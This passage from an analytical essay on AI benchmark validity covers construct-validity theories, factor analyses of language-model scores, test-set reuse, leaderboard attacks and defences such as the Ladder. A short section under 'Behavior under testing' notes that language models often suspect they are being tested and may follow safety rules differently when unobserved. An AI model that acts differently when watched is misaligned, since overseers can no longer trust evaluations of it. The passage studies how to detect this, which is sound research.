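Nguyen doubts that notions of intelligence form such a hard core in AI, since researchers use the word for different things. A narrower candidate for coding benchmarks is the idea that fixing real software under hidden tests measures programming skill. The tasks, graders and precautions against leaks form the protective belt. Replacing one benchmark with another is then a repair to the belt if it leads to a new prediction that could turn out false.

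SWE-Bench Pro V2 does well by this standard. If the instructions were at fault, systems should succeed once the missing information is added, even though the hidden tests stay the same. They mostly did, though they could have kept failing. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading also tested a prediction that could have failed, since loosening the flagged tests might have allowed no more failing solutions to pass than loosening the others.

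OpenAI's move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro is a weaker case. The company had checked the new benchmark for memorized answers and correctly found fewer. It had not audited the tasks comparably, although faulty tasks were half of its case against the old benchmark. Faulty tasks in the new one led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation five months later. This looks more like haste than evasion, because OpenAI did apply the same kind of scrutiny to its own recommendation and published an embarrassing result.

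Ganhotra sees a pattern in which the field adopts a benchmark, pushes scores toward the maximum and moves on to another. It is reasonable to replace a benchmark that systems have solved, so the pattern alone is not a sign of degeneration. The test is whether people revise the conclusions they drew from the old benchmark. A company is evading the evidence if it abandons a benchmark as broken but still advertises the lead it once held on it. It is also evading the evidence if it discovers the faults only after losing the lead, unless an audit that covers its own successes finds the same faults.

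Skeptics have to meet the same standard. Anyone who took 23% on SWE-Bench Pro as a sign of what language models cannot do should give similar weight to the later 80.3%, or else show which assumption failed, using evidence that would have counted equally against the 23%. Memorization is a legitimate explanation to propose, since the solutions are public. Researchers can test it by checking whether scores fall back on comparable tasks written after the models were trained, as they should if memorization explains the rise.

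## Whether a score measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark score may not measure the ability it is named after, even if every item is sound and no system has seen the answers. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems that its creators describe as a way to probe reasoning. A system has to understand the story, work out the steps, do the arithmetic and put the answer in the form the grader expects, so a wrong answer may have little to do with reasoning. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, but find it less clear whether it measures logical reasoning.

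Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two threats to validity that he thinks are present in every test. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as a reasoning benchmark does if it contains only arithmetic problems. It may also be too broad, so that something irrelevant affects the scores. A history exam with difficult wording gives poor readers lower scores than their knowledge of history deserves, and a reading test with a famous passage favors anyone who already knows it. Contamination gives language models the same unfair advantage.

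### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

An employer can compare a typing test with how fast people type at work, but nobody can directly measure a person's anxiety or reasoning ability to compare a test with. A committee of the American Psychological Association faced this problem in the early 1950s, when it tried to decide what test makers should establish before they publish a test. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), proposed an answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They hold that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and they call the system of laws around a construct, such as anxiety, its nomological network. The laws may connect constructs with each other, but at least some must connect them with things people can observe.

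In their imaginary example, scores on a test of proneness to anxiety have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no such relation.) That result alone could mean that the test measures academic ambition. But the scores also have a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and almost none with social class or career goals, a pattern that anxiety explains but ambition does not.

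A network can also connect facts that no simple definition would cover. A well-known personality questionnaire has a scale for psychopathic tendencies. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored high on it, and so did Broadway actors and students who later dropped out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl note that clinicians familiar with the questionnaire would have guessed all of these results.

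Messick, like Kane, treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, and he counts the consequences of using the score as part of the evidence. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* sets out the method behind the first section's chain of claims from score to ability. Each interpretation has its own chain, so the evidence a test needs depends on the details of the interpretation, as Kane (1990) argued earlier in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*.

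Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. They think researchers should spend less effort on how an attribute relates to other attributes and more on how it produces the scores.

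The three accounts would require different evidence from a benchmark of reasoning.

| Account | What makes the score valid | What a reasoning benchmark would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Scores behave as a stated network of laws predicts | A theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities and to particular tasks, and scores from many systems that follow it |
| Messick and Kane | The argument from the score to its interpretation and use holds up | For choosing a system to fill in tax forms: items that call for the relevant reasoning, a format that does not distort scores, fewer mistakes on real forms by high scorers, and acceptable consequences |
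| Borsboom and colleagues | The ability exists and causes the score | Something inside the model that amounts to reasoning, and proof that it produces the answers, for instance that disabling it lowers the score |

### The case for a network

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving the way people do when they reason. Researchers studying models' inner workings have mostly traced narrow things, such as how a model represents Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, or how it adds numbers. Someone who accepts Borsboom's conditions could conclude that nobody should attribute abilities to models. Freiesleben rejects this as too restrictive, because words such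 as "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do.

Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a theoretical network to support them, so his account and the network account are partly complementary. Freiesleben expects Kane's approach to become more useful once researchers have better theories of what models can do and turn to the legal and ethical uses of scores.

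Freiesleben's own procedure begins with a theory. He suggests Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task that belongs to reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, and check that each benchmark agrees with other tests of the same task. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. Researchers would then test whether the reasoning score relates to other scores as the theory predicts. For example, models that reason better should also have better working memory, but not necessarily more emotional intelligence. If the predictions fail, researchers have to revise the benchmarks or the theory.

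Designers often start by building a "reasoning" benchmark, so they can easily leave out part of the construct. Freiesleben's procedure would reveal such gaps, but it faces several difficulties.

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people, and early evidence suggests that it fits language models poorly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 models into the theory's categories but could not get an acceptable fit. The results did fit a structure with one general factor that affected every benchmark and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Freiesleben accepts that the right network for models may differ from the human one. He starts with the human theory because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human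 sense. But if researchers revise the network until it fits the models, "reasoning" may no longer have that sense.

Duhem's problem also arises when scores conflict with a theory, because the theory may be wrong about models or one of the benchmarks may be bad. For example, Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have only begun to validate them. That is a sensible starting point, but researchers who always blame the benchmarks will miss cases where models differ from people.

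Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, are not enough to establish validity. Freiesleben replies that if reasoning does cause the scores, it will also produce the expected correlations, so their absence counts against a benchmark whether validity is defined by causation or by correlation. Correlations are therefore a necessary test, but something other than reasoning might also produce them.

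Psychologists have seldom followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. One reason is that it is hard to test the same people on many constructs. But Freiesleben points out that it is easy to run one more benchmark on the same model.

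### Convergent and discriminant evidence

If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, systems that do well on one should also do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. The two sets of scores should also agree more with each other than with scores on an unrelated test, such as a geography quiz. Psychologists call this discriminant evidence. Without discriminant evidence, researchers can't distinguish mathematical ability from a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

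Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, whose scores have a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the reliable variation in the scores then has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also have a correlation of 0.60 with success at a practical puzzle that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36%. The share would then be between 36% and 84%.

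Scores on two tests can correlate for reasons other than the ability both tests are meant to measure. If both are multiple choice, for example, part of the correlation may come from skill at eliminating options. A correlation also stays the same if every system's score rises by ten points, so convergent evidence can support the claim that one system has more of an ability than another, but not a claim about how much of it either system has.

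### Separating ability from model size

Researchers often look for convergent and discriminant patterns with a latent factor model, which explains many scores by a few unobserved abilities:

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ lists one system's scores on all the benchmarks, $f$ lists its level of each ability, and $L$ contains the weight of each ability in each score. The last term, $e$, covers random error and anything peculiar to a single benchmark, such as confusing instructions. The same ability should have a large weight in the scores on two mathematics benchmarks and a small weight in the score on a geography benchmark. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers estimate the weights from the scores alone and name the abilities afterward.

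Language models with more adjustable parameters tend to do better on almost everything, so a factor this method finds behind all the scores may reflect model size rather than ability. Ilić and Gignac found an "artificial general ability" that accounted for about 66% of the variation in their benchmark results, but Kearns suspected that it was a stand-in for size.

To test this, Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicts. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

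Kearns then changed the factor model in two ways. One was to let the abilities depend on model size. The other was to allow for the fact that scores cannot go below the guessing rate or above 100%. In the curve that Kearns used, which comes from educational testing, the expected score $B$ depends on ability $\theta$ as follows:

$$B = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}},$$

where $c$ is the guessing rate, $\beta$ the difficulty of the task and $\alpha$ how steeply scores rise with ability. Reversing this formula turns scores into a scale without a floor or ceiling. With four answer options, going from 90% to 95% counts for almost three times as much on the new scale as going from 60% to 65%.

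| Scores | Model size included | Shares of the common variation due to the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaled | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size and that including size showed it to be an illusion. The results do not quite support this, because the dominant factor disappears once the scores are rescaled, whether or not the analysis includes size. The factor seems to have come largely from treating raw percentages as if they rose in a straight line with ability. Adding size improved the two statistics that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but the rescaled version without size fitted best on the other measures.

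The three large factors are easier to interpret than a single general one. The first mainly affects simple counting and parsing, the second affects tasks that require common sense or recognizing sarcasm, and the third affects tasks that require tracking a changing situation over many steps. Scores on all three still rise with model size, though at different rates. Kearns named the factors by interpreting the results, and a stricter study would have predicted the groups of tasks in advance.

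Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict results on a new task. He left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the omitted task from the pattern in that task's remaining scores. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that ignores measurement error and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task. Both errors are much smaller than the error from size alone, so other benchmark scores seem to contain useful information that size does not.

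Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 models down to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results. Many openly available models are lightly modified copies of others, so the 4,395 models in Kearns's sample are not all independent. Even a perfect factor analysis would not satisfy Borsboom. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, which he co-wrote, argues that a model of differences between individuals does not show what happens inside any one of them. A factor that separates strong from weak language models may therefore not correspond to any mechanism in a particular model.

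### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators provide evidence of this kind. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced them to 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

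Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. But the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. Cronbach and Meehl had warned that if one person uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second will not convince the first. The same problem arises with "harmlessness" in language models.

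Benchmark items often came from whatever data was available. Of the papers, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. (The review's recommendations give 38.2% for all reuse, which does not match its results.) Data chosen for convenience made up the whole benchmark in 12.3% of the papers and part of it in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

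Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave the uncertainty of their scores when comparing systems. About half (53.4%) presented some evidence that their benchmark measures its intended construct, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar constructs. The nearly two thirds that made no such comparison cannot have offered convergent evidence, which requires one.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is much easier to settle whether a paper contains a statistical test than whether a definition is contested, which is a matter of judgment. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of the most widely quoted. A benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that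 it was, though users then have to find the evidence themselves.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A benchmark that provides weak evidence for a broad claim can still support a narrow one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, therefore start from the claim and work out what evidence it needs. They distinguish constructs from criteria, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook.

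They apply this to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If someone claims only that a system answers such questions accurately, the test measures that directly, so the main concerns are whether the questions cover the three subjects and whether the result holds under other conditions. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which is a good sign. But the choice of experts may have left some topics out, and without a comparison with other science tests, nobody knows how far the results carry over.

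If the claim is that systems with higher GPQA scores will also do better on doctoral qualifying exams, the important evidence is whether they do. Researchers can check this without agreeing on what scientific reasoning is. Salaudeen and colleagues draw here on the test theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen, who hold that a test can be valid for a practical purpose even if the construct behind it is vague or disputed.

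The claim that a system has general reasoning ability is much harder to support. It requires evidence that the test reflects the different parts of reasoning, and that its scores agree with other measures of reasoning and do not simply track something else, such as memorization. It also requires a network showing how reasoning relates to other abilities, and Salaudeen and colleagues say no explicit one exists yet for AI.

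For many users, a claim about what a score predicts would be enough. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis needs to know whether a benchmark predicts correct diagnoses, and doesn't need to know whether it also measures medical reasoning. Lawmakers have to rely more on claims about constructs, such as systemic risk, because they write rules for uses that nobody has tested yet. The EU's AI Act, for example, lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

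### Why a test for people may fail on machines

Much of the excitement about language models comes from their results on exams written for people. To compare a model with people on such an exam, the same score has to mean the same thing for both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. For a score $X$ and an ability $\theta$, it requires that

$$P(X \mid \theta,\ \text{person}) = P(X \mid \theta,\ \text{model}).$$

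Scores mean the same thing for people and models only if a person and a model with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score. Messick thought researchers could never permanently settle whether a score means the same thing across groups, even when all the groups are people.

Language models can violate this condition in several ways. Their training data may include the exam or close copies of it, and Freiesleben notes that this applies to standard intelligence tests too. Exam writers also rely on facts about people that may not hold for models. AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. As Bean and colleagues point out, success on such problems would not show how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models have had trouble with. Human exams rarely ask the same question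 in several wordings, but rewording a question can change whether a model gets it right.

Human exams can also be short because people's abilities tend to be correlated. A bar exam leaves out most of what lawyers do, such as noticing that a client is confused, but nearly everyone who takes it has had decades of practice with other people. A model may pass without the skills that the exam's writers could assume human candidates had, so an exam that covers enough of the construct for people may cover too little of it for models.

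Test makers usually check a human test on a representative sample of the people it is meant for. A representative sample of language models is harder to define. Kearns notes that companies may release only models that did well in internal tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than any human population. Correlations among last year's models may not hold for this year's.

Researchers can test for invariance by matching test-takers from two groups on their total score and comparing how they do on each item. If people and models with the same total get different items right, those items work differently for the two groups. This method can miss a bias that affects every item, because the total is calculated from the same items being tested. If training data made the whole exam easier for models, their totals would be too high and no single item would stand out.

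If the same score can reflect different levels of ability in people and models (a failure of invariance), the ranking of the models may still hold, but the failure undermines the claim that a model reasons "at human level", because that claim compares the model's score directly with human scores.

### Behavior under testing

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. People often behave differently when tested. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies in which psychologists told some people to answer a questionnaire truthfully and others to make themselves look good to an employer. Scores that change a lot with such instructions reveal little about how a person typically behaves.

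The same doubt applies to current language models, which often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. It matters more for claims about what a system usually does, such as whether it follows safety rules when nobody is checking, than for claims about what it can do. A correct proof is correct whether or not the system treated the task as a test. Researchers can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. A difference shows that the signs affect behavior, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that the model would behave the same outside a test, because it may have recognized the test both times.

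## Reusing a hidden test set

Developers can tune a system to a test without seeing the answers, because the scores reveal information about them. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no items and its organizer publishes only scores. A developer submits a list of answers, scores 70.0%, changes one answer from yes to no, and submits again. A rise to 70.2% means the correct answer to that item is no, and a fall to 69.8% means it is yes. About 500 such submissions would reveal the whole answer key.

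Few developers would do this deliberately, and competitions usually limit how often people can submit. But a weaker form occurs whenever someone looks at a score before deciding what to build next. This dependence of later systems on earlier scores from the same test set is called adaptivity. It means the test items are no longer independent of the systems, even without contamination.

### How many systems one test set can judge

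One test set can judge a surprisingly large number of systems if someone fixes them all in advance. For a single system, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its score on $n$ items differs from its expected score by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$P\big(|\hat{S}(f)-S(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

For $k$ systems, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most $k$ times as large, a rule known as the union bound. To keep it below $\beta$, the test needs

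$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2k/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

items. For an error of two percentage points ($\varepsilon = 0.02$) and a failure probability of 5% ($\beta = 0.05$), that is about 4,600 items for one system, 13,200 for a thousand and 21,900 for a million. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of $k$, so a test set of moderate size could apparently serve a whole field for years.

The calculation fails once systems depend on earlier scores. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a system that is as likely to be lucky on the test items as unlucky. A developer who has seen the scores can pick the lucky systems and build the next one from them.

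### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this without any knowledge of the subject. Imagine a competition with 20,000 yes/no items, of which 10,000 count toward a public leaderboard and the other 10,000 decide the final ranking. In a slightly strengthened version of the attack, a competitor does the following:

1. Fill in 400 answer sheets at random and submit them all.
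2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50% on the leaderboard.
3. For each item, take the majority answer among the 400 sheets, and submit the result.

The final sheet scores about 56% on the leaderboard items and 50% on the others. The random sheets score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. After step 2 they all score at least 50% on the leaderboard, and their average is 50.4%. The vote adds up these tiny advantages. On a typical leaderboard item, 201.6 of the 400 sheets are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 56% of the time. The scores contained no information about the other 10,000 items, where the vote is still a coin toss. As long as $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the leaderboard score of the final sheet is roughly

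$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

(Blum and Hardt discard the sheets that score below half. That leaves about 200 votes and gives about 54.5%.)

If the competitor had fixed all 401 sheets in advance, the union bound would have guaranteed with 95% confidence that no score was off by more than 2.2 points, but the final sheet's score is off by more than 6. The test set would need about 250,000 items to limit the gain from an attack with a thousand random sheets to two points, whereas 13,200 items are enough for a thousand systems fixed in advance.

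A union bound over only the sheets the competitor submitted fails here because the last sheet could have been any of $2^{400}$, depending on which of the first 400 scored below half. A union bound over all of those possible sheets allows an error of about 12 points, and the error from the attack is within that limit. The risk therefore depends on how many different systems the scores could have led to, which can be far more than the number submitted.

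Rounding the scores does little to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt show that it still works if the published scores are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places at the time, which would have protected only tests with more than ten billion items.

### The reusable holdout

Statisticians knew of a similar problem long before leaderboards. In a 1983 simulation, David Freedman fitted an equation to data with no real relationships, dropped the variables that looked unimportant, and refitted it with the rest. The second fit showed "significant" relationships. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues use this example to show that adaptive analysis can mislead honest researchers, and offer a remedy from privacy research.

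Their remedy, the reusable holdout, gives a researcher free use of a training set but puts a program called Thresholdout between the researcher and the test set. When the researcher wants to check a system, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the system's score on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, for example one percentage point plus a little random noise, it returns the training score. The researcher learns only that this score was about right.
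3. If they differ by more, it returns the test score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The noise makes the program's answers differentially private. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item and any set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$P\big(M(S)\in O\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(S')\in O\big).$$

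The definition comes from efforts to publish statistics about people without revealing anyone's data. It also limits tuning, because a researcher cannot fit a system to individual items if no single item noticeably changes what the researcher sees. Dwork and colleagues prove that if someone chooses a system using a procedure that meets this definition, the probability that its score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $6e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$. This is almost as good as Hoeffding's bound for a fixed system. Processing a private output further cannot make it less private, so the result holds however the researcher uses the answers.

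For Thresholdout, the guarantee is that with probability at least $1-\beta$ every answer lies within $\tau$ of the expected score until the budget runs out. For $m$ questions and a budget of $B$, the test set needs on the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}$$

items. The first factor is what fixed systems would require. The second is the price of adaptivity, and it depends on how often the training score was misleading, not on how many questions the researcher asked.

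Dwork and colleagues tried Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random yes/no label, so no system could do better than 50%. A simulated researcher kept measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them. With an ordinary test set, the resulting system appeared more than 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the threshold in this experiment. When 20 of the measurements carried information about the label, the researcher still found a good system. The experiment shows that the method can work with less noise than the proof requires.

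Thresholdout would be hard to apply to most language-model benchmarks. It saves its budget by confirming scores from a training set, which works when the training and test items come from the same source. Language-model benchmarks usually have no such training set, so nearly every query to the test set would use up part of the budget.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard does not need an accurate score for every submission. It only has to show how good the best one so far is, and Blum and Hardt use this to design a simpler method, the Ladder. The organizer chooses a step size $\eta$, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of each team's best published score. When a new submission arrives:

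1. The organizer scores it on the hidden test set.
2. If the score beats the team's record by more than $\eta$, the organizer publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, and it becomes the new record.
3. Otherwise the organizer shows the old record again, so the team learns only that it has not clearly improved.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a team can set only about $1/\eta$ records, however many systems it submits. A list of the record-setting submissions and their scores contains everything the team has learned. With a step of five points and a million submissions, about 580 bits are enough to store this list, whereas reporting whether each submission scored above or below half would take a million bits. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to every system that these short lists could lead to.

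| Situation | Order of the worst error in the best score |
|---|---|
| All $k$ systems fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ |
| Adaptive submissions, ordinary leaderboard | $\sqrt{k/n}$ or more |
| Adaptive submissions, Ladder | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ |

The Ladder's error grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but halving it takes about eight times as many test items, compared with four times as many for fixed systems. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced this to between five and six times as many by adding randomness. The guarantees are also weak for tests of ordinary size. For 400 submissions to a 10,000-item test, Blum and Hardt's proof limits the error to about 16 points at best, which is worse than the damage the guessing attack does to an ordinary leaderboard.

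The practical case for the Ladder therefore depends on experiments. Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a statistical test, which counts a submission as an improvement if it beats the record by more than one standard error of the difference. They ran the guessing attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 items. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as luck alone would produce among that many random sheets. This is because random sheets seldom set records. Only six or seven out of 400 would be expected to, and the attacker learns nothing useful from the rest.

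Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had. The few changes among the top ten were not statistically significant, so honest competitors would have lost little if Kaggle had used the Ladder.

A competitor with several accounts can get around the limit on records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping a record for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team, which works even if one person holds many accounts.

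Both methods limit what they answer. This is hard to avoid because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can use $n$ items to accurately answer many more than $n^2$ arbitrary adaptive questions.

### What happened on real benchmarks

By these calculations, heavily used benchmarks could have become worthless. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar checked two of them by building new test sets with the original procedures. On the new ImageNet test set, mentioned earlier, scores fell but the ranking hardly changed. On the new CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), and the systems again kept their order.

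Such drops probably came from differences between the new and old images that remained despite the matching procedures, rather than from adaptivity. The gains of later systems largely carried over to the new images. Adaptivity should have made those gains shrink or disappear, because the developers of later systems had more scores to learn from.

Kaggle competitions offer a more direct comparison, because competitors see public scores for months and a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The result may not carry over fully to other leaderboards. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, and because a separate test set decides the winner, its competitors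 have less reason to chase the public score than a company that wants to advertise its place on a public leaderboard.

Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when researchers openly tune on the test set. They studied hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. The standard advice is to choose them with a separate validation set, but the published code for several well-known image and language systems uses the same data to choose them and to compute the reported score. One reason is that some benchmarks' official test labels are not public, so researchers use the validation set for both purposes.

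The experiment covered two image or signal benchmarks and three language benchmarks, with eight model designs on each. For each design on each benchmark, the researchers made 30 random splits of the data and trained 30 versions per split, 36,000 models in all. They then compared the version that did best on the validation set with the version that did best on the test set.

Tuning on the test set raised the average score for each of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark. The gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 35 of the 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. This comparison slightly understates the problem, because averaging over more runs reduces random variation but leaves the bias in place.

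The effect on ranks depended on whether rival designs were also tuned on the test set. When every design was, only 2 of the 40 overtook a rival, and both differences were within the noise. When one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that comparisons among test-tuned results can be meaningful if researchers disclose the tuning. That conclusion relies on everyone doing about the same amount of tuning, which readers of a leaderboard usually can't check.

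These ranks are also based on averages over 30 runs, whereas published results often come from one. Within single runs, tuning everything on the test set reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of designs on average. Ordinary variation between two runs reversed more, from 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

This experiment provides little evidence about full adaptivity, because its 30 versions were drawn at random and did not depend on each other's scores. It measured the effect of picking the best-scoring version from a fixed list. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gains.

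### Why reuse has done so little damage

Researchers have proposed several reasons why reusing test sets has worked so much better in practice than in the worst case. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review most of them before testing one.

Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that competing systems are often very similar. If two systems give the same answer to 95% of 10,000 items, their scores can differ only because of the other 500, and the standard deviation of the difference is at most 0.22 points. For two unrelated systems that each score 70%, it is 0.65 points. The scores of systems that share most of their mistakes also rise and fall together when the items change, which helps explain why ranks change less than scores. Blum and Hardt saw this in the photograph competition. When they split the test data at random, the 50 best submissions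 mostly did better on the same half. Similarity helps less when a leaderboard compares very different kinds of systems.

In 2019, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proposed another reason, that many benchmarks have more than two possible answers per question. A wrong answer on a yes/no test reveals the right one, and the guessing attack relies on this when it reverses a sheet of answers. In ImageNet, a wrong answer leaves 999 possibilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because ranks on the three language benchmarks in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment were nearly as stable as on the others, even though those three have only two possible answers.

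A further explanation is that successful systems have short descriptions. Arora and Zhang (2021) imagine explaining a system to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If $b$ bits are enough to explain it, the system is one of at most $2^b$ that could have been described, and the union bound limits the error to

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}}.$$

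For 10,000 items and 95% confidence, this bound is 3 points for a 20-bit description and 6 points for a 100-bit one. It doesn't depend on how many scores the developer saw along the way. A developer may run hundreds of experiments and still produce a model that an expert could rebuild from a few familiar choices, whereas the answer sheet from the guessing attack depends on 400 separate results.

### Automated research agents

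This explanation is hard to test on human researchers, who can't forget the scores they have seen. Bertran and colleagues tested it on AI agents, which start each session knowing only what is in their instructions and what they learned in training. For up to several hundred rounds, one agent, the explorer, wrote training code, trained models and saw their scores on a hidden validation set. A second agent condensed the explorer's strategy into a short message. A third, the reproducer, received only that message and the training data, and had to rebuild the model. All three were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

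The experiment covered eight tasks, including classifying images, predicting incomes from census data and training a small language model. Messages of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) were usually enough. The reproducer matched or beat the explorer, allowing for a 5% margin, at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. With an empty message, the reproducer did no better than the explorer's first attempt. For the language model, the explorer had changed about 30 of the default settings. A 16-token message was enough to preserve the model's performance, but an 8-token one was not.

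The explorers also showed no sign of overfitting. Even after hundreds of rounds, their scores on the hidden validation set stayed close to their scores on a separate test set that no agent could access. Most of these tasks had validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 items, so agents that use much smaller ones might do worse.

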